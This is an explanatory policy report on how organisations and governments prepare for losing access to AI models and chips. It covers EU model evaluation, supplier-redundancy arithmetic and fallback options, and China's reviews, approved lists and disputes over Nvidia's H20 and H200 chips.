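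**Evaluation.** Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission will invite proposals for a European one, which must cover cybersecurity. The organisation's results will help AI companies comply with the AI Act and inform the Commission's supervision of them, but it will not certify models. It could also tell users which of the remaining models is the best replacement after a withdrawal, and could do so sooner if it tested possible replacements in advance.

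The Commission wants to let organisations run advanced models for cyber defence on European supercomputers. This only works for models whose weights they can obtain, so an AI Factory can run an open-weight model but not Fable, unless Anthropic hands over the weights. The Commission has therefore also given computing time to a consortium that is building an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.

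The sums in the table are small compared with the cost of building European frontier models. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only €200 billion, the €300 million would cover 0.15% of it, and that money is for other purposes. The Commission argues that not building such models could cost Europe even more, but it gives no estimate. A 19-day interruption, during which customers could use older models, is weak evidence for spending on that scale. A permanent loss of all American models would be much more expensive, and the case for the investment depends largely on how likely such a loss is.

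### When a second supplier helps

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing its AI supplier. If it adds a second supplier with the same, independent risk, its chance of losing both in a given year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or once in 400 years instead of once in 20.

Now suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared cause that makes the company lose both suppliers at once, such as an order from one government that covers both. Each supplier's separate risk is then about 1%, so the chance that both fail separately in the same year is about 0.01%. The total chance of losing both is about 4%.

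| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% |
| Two suppliers with independent risks | 0.25% |
| Three suppliers with independent risks | About 0.01% |
| Two suppliers with a 4% shared cause | About 4% |
| Three suppliers with the same 4% shared cause | About 4% |
| One supplier, plus a fallback that the shared cause can't affect and that fails independently in 5% of years | 0.25% |

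If losing all its AI would cost the company €1 million, a second supplier with an independent risk saves it an average of €47,500 a year. With the shared cause, the saving is only about €10,000. A backup contract costing €20,000 a year is therefore worth buying only in the first case.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and two restrictions in one summer are too few to estimate them from. The illustration is still useful because it draws attention to what the suppliers have in common. Two AI companies may be subject to the same government, rent servers from the same cloud provider or depend on the same software component. The Pentagon's new suppliers protect it if one of them falls behind or objects to a contract term. But because they are also American, they would offer European customers much less protection against an order from Washington.

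### Comparing the alternatives

A company can prepare for the loss of a hosted model by signing up a second supplier, keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, or using a model made in its own country.

| | Second hosted supplier | Open-weight fallback | Domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually low: a second contract, adapted prompts and repeated tests | Moderate to high: servers and people to run them | Low for a customer if a good model exists, very high for whoever has to build it |
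| Losses it covers | Bankruptcy, a contract dispute or an order against one company | Any withdrawal by the maker or a foreign government, for the copy already downloaded | An order from a foreign government |
| Losses it doesn't cover | An order that affects both suppliers, or a failure they share | The end of updates, or a ban on using the model | Failure of the domestic company, or an order from the company's own government |
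| Added security burden | More access keys, and a second company that receives the data | The company must secure the servers, check the file and screen requests itself | Another set of weights to protect from theft, perhaps at a young company |

For most businesses, a second supplier is the sensible first step because it costs little and covers the common ways of losing a supplier. But companies often switch between suppliers through a program such as LiteLLM, and an attacker who breaks into that program gets the API keys for both. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the second supplier's key out of the program until it is needed and setting a low spending limit on that key.

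A European organisation that keeps an open-weight model on its own servers could still use it if the US government ordered American companies to stop serving their models, whereas a second American supplier might be cut off too. The Commission encourages organisations to use open models for defence and notes that they are catching up with the frontier. The fallback may still be noticeably worse at difficult tasks, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which brings the risk of a hidden backdoor. A power company could reasonably accept a weaker model that it trusts for the few weeks it is without its usual one. It would need to keep the fallback servers patched even when they are not in use, because idle machines are easily forgotten and become easy to break into.

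Domestic models are the only one of these options that most companies can't arrange themselves, and they don't remove political risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it in the EU if the maker breaks certain safety rules. This power is more predictable than the one Lutnick used, because the AI Act sets out when it applies, but a customer who loses a model will have the same work to do. A national model used by every hospital and ministry would also be a single point of failure.

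Whichever option a company chooses, it needs to try the replacement before an emergency. The heating-parts firm could run 200 old customer conversations through its backup model every three months and have one employee spend an eight-hour day checking the answers. At €35 an hour, this would cost €1,120 a year in staff time. The firm should include some messages from customers trying to get refunds dishonestly, because a backup model that answers questions about boilers well may still be much easier to trick than the usual one.

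## China's replacement of foreign technology

The Chinese government has spent years preparing to lose access to American technology. It reviews sensitive purchases, requires testing of some equipment before sale and steers state buyers towards domestic products. Its stated reasons include American export controls and the fear of hidden features in foreign chips, while foreign critics say the policy protects Chinese industry. AI chips are the hardest technology to replace. By one estimate, Chinese AI companies still got nearly half of their computing power from chips made by the American company Nvidia in 2026.

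### Reviews, tests and approved lists

China's main cybersecurity law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to undergo a national security review before buying network products or services that may affect national security. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the law as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The detailed review rules, published in English in *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2022), cover servers, cloud services and large software systems, among other things.

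A Chinese power company that wants servers with American AI chips to help balance the grid must judge whether the purchase could affect national security. If so, it must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a review. The supplier must promise not to take data illegally, control the company's equipment or cut off supply without reasonable grounds. Officials then assess the risk of sabotage, the diversity of sources and the chance that politics, diplomacy or trade disputes will interrupt supply. Even perfectly secure American chips would do badly on the last criterion, because the United States has restricted their export since 2022.

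An ordinary review can take up to 70 working days (14 weeks). If the agencies disagree, a special procedure can add 90 working days or more. A company that uses a product that has not had a required review, or has failed one, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

China requires makers of "key network equipment" and specialised security products to have them certified or tested against compulsory national standards before selling them, whoever the buyer is. The first catalogue of these products, from 2017, listed routers, switches, servers and the controllers that run industrial machines, according to Table.Media (2022). It did not list AI chips, though it might cover the servers that contain them. The requirements stayed unclear until February 2021, and by late 2022 most of the companies that had gone through certification were domestic.

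China also gives state buyers lists of approved products. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a government procurement list. According to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*, the list, which goes to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, included no foreign makers.

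A separate, officially announced list followed on 26 May 2026, when two state-backed evaluation centres approved AI chips as "secure and reliable" for the first time. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reported that they passed nine chips from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei and Alibaba, but none from Cambricon. This doesn't mean that Cambricon failed, because companies can choose whether to submit their chips, according to an anonymous source cited in Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*.

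| Measure | Who has to act | What officials look at | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity review | Operators of critical infrastructure | Sabotage, data theft and interruption of supply | Published rules |
| Compulsory testing | Makers of listed equipment | Compliance with national standards | Published law and catalogue |
| "Secure and reliable" list | Makers who want to sell to the state | Security and reliability of the product | Official announcement |
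| December 2025 procurement list | State buyers | Unclear | Press report |
| Limits on foreign AI chips | State-funded data centres and AI companies | Mainly the chip's origin | Mostly press reports |

### What the amended law says about AI

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added Article 20, which covers AI. In it, the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and "security supervision". The state also encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

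The article creates no specific duties for companies. It doesn't mention data poisoning or prompt injection, or explain how to protect a model's weights. Other amendments will probably affect AI companies more. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for security failures rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other network operators. Both maximums apply only when the consequences are serious, such as a large data leak.

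The amendments also added penalties to the testing rule, which previously had none, as Chambers' *Key points of China's Cybersecurity Law amendments* noted. Authorities can now confiscate the gains from selling untested equipment, add a fine of up to five times that amount and, in severe cases, close the business.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. A backdoor here means a hidden way to control the hardware, not a trigger in a model's weights. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

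In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC referred to "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips. It said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

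According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, one American lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restricting when they could start up, to stop them from being smuggled to China. The proposal gave Beijing reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it concerned future chips and is weak evidence about those already on sale.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contain any of the three. It argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Nvidia also had an incentive to deny having one, because it risked losing a large market.

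A buyer could reduce the risk of remote shutdown without settling the dispute. Remote shutdown needs a signal, so a data centre could block its AI servers from contacting outside networks. This would not help with a chip that needs regular authorisation to keep running, because isolation would make it stop. A buyer could detect that design by running a few chips offline for several months before placing a large order. The CAC does not appear to have published any findings from its inquiry.

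### Published policy and reported instructions

In November 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The government did not publish this guidance, so its exact scope and exceptions are uncertain.

Officials' public statements are milder. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a state research centre, reported on a May 2026 press conference at which a spokesperson for the national planning agency said it was guiding Chinese AI models to adapt to domestic chips, to keep the technology "independent and controllable". This guidance falls short of a ban on foreign chips.

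Beijing also made exceptions when its companies ran short of chips. In December 2025, Washington had approved exports of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, and arranged to collect a 25% tariff on the sales. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese government was considering letting companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to temporarily ease a shortage of training chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

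By November the Chinese and US governments were both blocking the trade in Nvidia's H200 chips. Reuters reported that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centres outside the United States. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some export licences. Beijing called the new rules "economic coercion" (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

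### Security or protection for industry?

The American restrictions make China's concern about supply easy to defend. Any government whose companies could lose their main source of chips would look for another. The H20 affair is less convincing as a security measure. If officials believed that Nvidia had hidden kill switches in its chips, it would be odd for them to let leading AI companies buy 200,000 of its more powerful chips a year later.

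Officials could answer that a remote shutdown would only delay ByteDance's work and lose it money, while a remote shutdown of a power grid could kill people. This argument would justify exceptions for private AI companies, but not a ban covering every state-funded data centre.

The foreign complaint about protectionism also has some support. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* reports that the Financial Times described the December list as a way to boost the use of Chinese chips in the public sector. A company that cannot get on an approved list loses sales even if its product is secure.

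China's general procurement rules define "domestic" differently again. In a 2026 bid to equip exam rooms in Shanghai, the supplier 上海申腾信息技术有限公司 declared that computers from the Taiwanese company ASUS were domestic products because ASUS made them in a factory near the city. Suppliers use the form to report the share of component costs from China and the location of key parts and production steps, but not who controls the manufacturer. Such a rule supports Chinese factories and may help maintain supplies in a crisis, but it does little to protect against hidden features designed abroad.

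### How good the domestic chips are

Chinese chips can run leading models. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, versions adapted to Huawei and Cambricon chips were ready the same day, according to an April issue of *网信产业动态周报*. But running a model is easier than training one, and the announcement doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips. Alibaba called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but this is the company's own claim and compares the chip only with others in China.

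Software also makes it harder for China to replace Nvidia's chips. Li (2026) argued in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* that Chinese companies still want these chips partly because developers have written much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Switching to another chipmaker means rewriting and retesting that code, which adds a cost not included in the price of the chip.

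The larger problem in late 2026 is supply. SMIC, China's top chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told Kok and colleagues. ABS News Service's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan also blamed low yields, meaning that many chips on each silicon wafer don't work.

Low yields raise the cost per chip as well as limiting supply. In a hypothetical example, a wafer costs $12,000 to process and has room for 60 chips. If 80% of them work, the manufacturer gets 48 chips at $250 each. If 30% work, it gets 18 at $667 each. A government can subsidise the difference, but subsidies alone won't increase the number of working chips per wafer.

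Several AI companies expect delays. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, thinks losing overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its main releases from six months to more than a year, according to the South Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rules set "everyone back in China", but he also said domestic chips were improving very fast.

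### Has substitution made systems safer?

A chip designed and made in China gives the US government fewer ways to interfere with it, which benefits a power grid or a ministry that uses it. But it doesn't protect against poisoned training data, prompt injection or stolen passwords, which work the same way on any chip. Domestic chips can also have accidental flaws, and a list of products that passed a security evaluation doesn't show which attacks the evaluators tried. Showing that replacing foreign chips has improved security overall would require comparing flaws or successful attacks in systems with domestic and foreign chips, and the Chinese government does not appear to have published such a comparison.

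Some of China's dependence on foreign suppliers has become dependence on Chinese companies. The seven makers on the May list are less independent of one another than they look if several of them need the same factories. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from their rivals, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested early in their own data centres. Washington can't order Alibaba to cut off a Chinese start-up, but Alibaba might put its own models first when capacity runs short.

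Chinese AI companies also continued to depend on Nvidia after its sales in China fell. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and nearly none for much of 2026. Yet 정 reported that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from Nvidia chips rented abroad and 22% from smuggled ones. The estimate for smuggled chips must be rough, since smugglers don't report their sales.

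The institute measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Before the November rules, it expected China's total to grow from 4.6 million at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Without the rented chips, the total would reach 6 million, about a third less than forecast but still more than in 2026. That total would include smuggled chips, and American officials are also trying to stop the smuggling.

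Renting foreign chips is riskier than buying them. A company that owns an Nvidia chip can keep using it after an export ban, unless the chip has a kill switch. A company that rents one abroad can lose access when the American government or the government of the company renting it out changes the rules. Companies already renting out chips have until February 2027 to get an American licence or stop. The 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would have equalled roughly 60% of the computing power that Chinese companies were renting, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. By keeping them out, the Chinese government avoided the risk of a backdoor, though nobody has publicly shown that one exists. It also left Chinese companies more exposed to the cut-off that the American government announced eleven days after the report.
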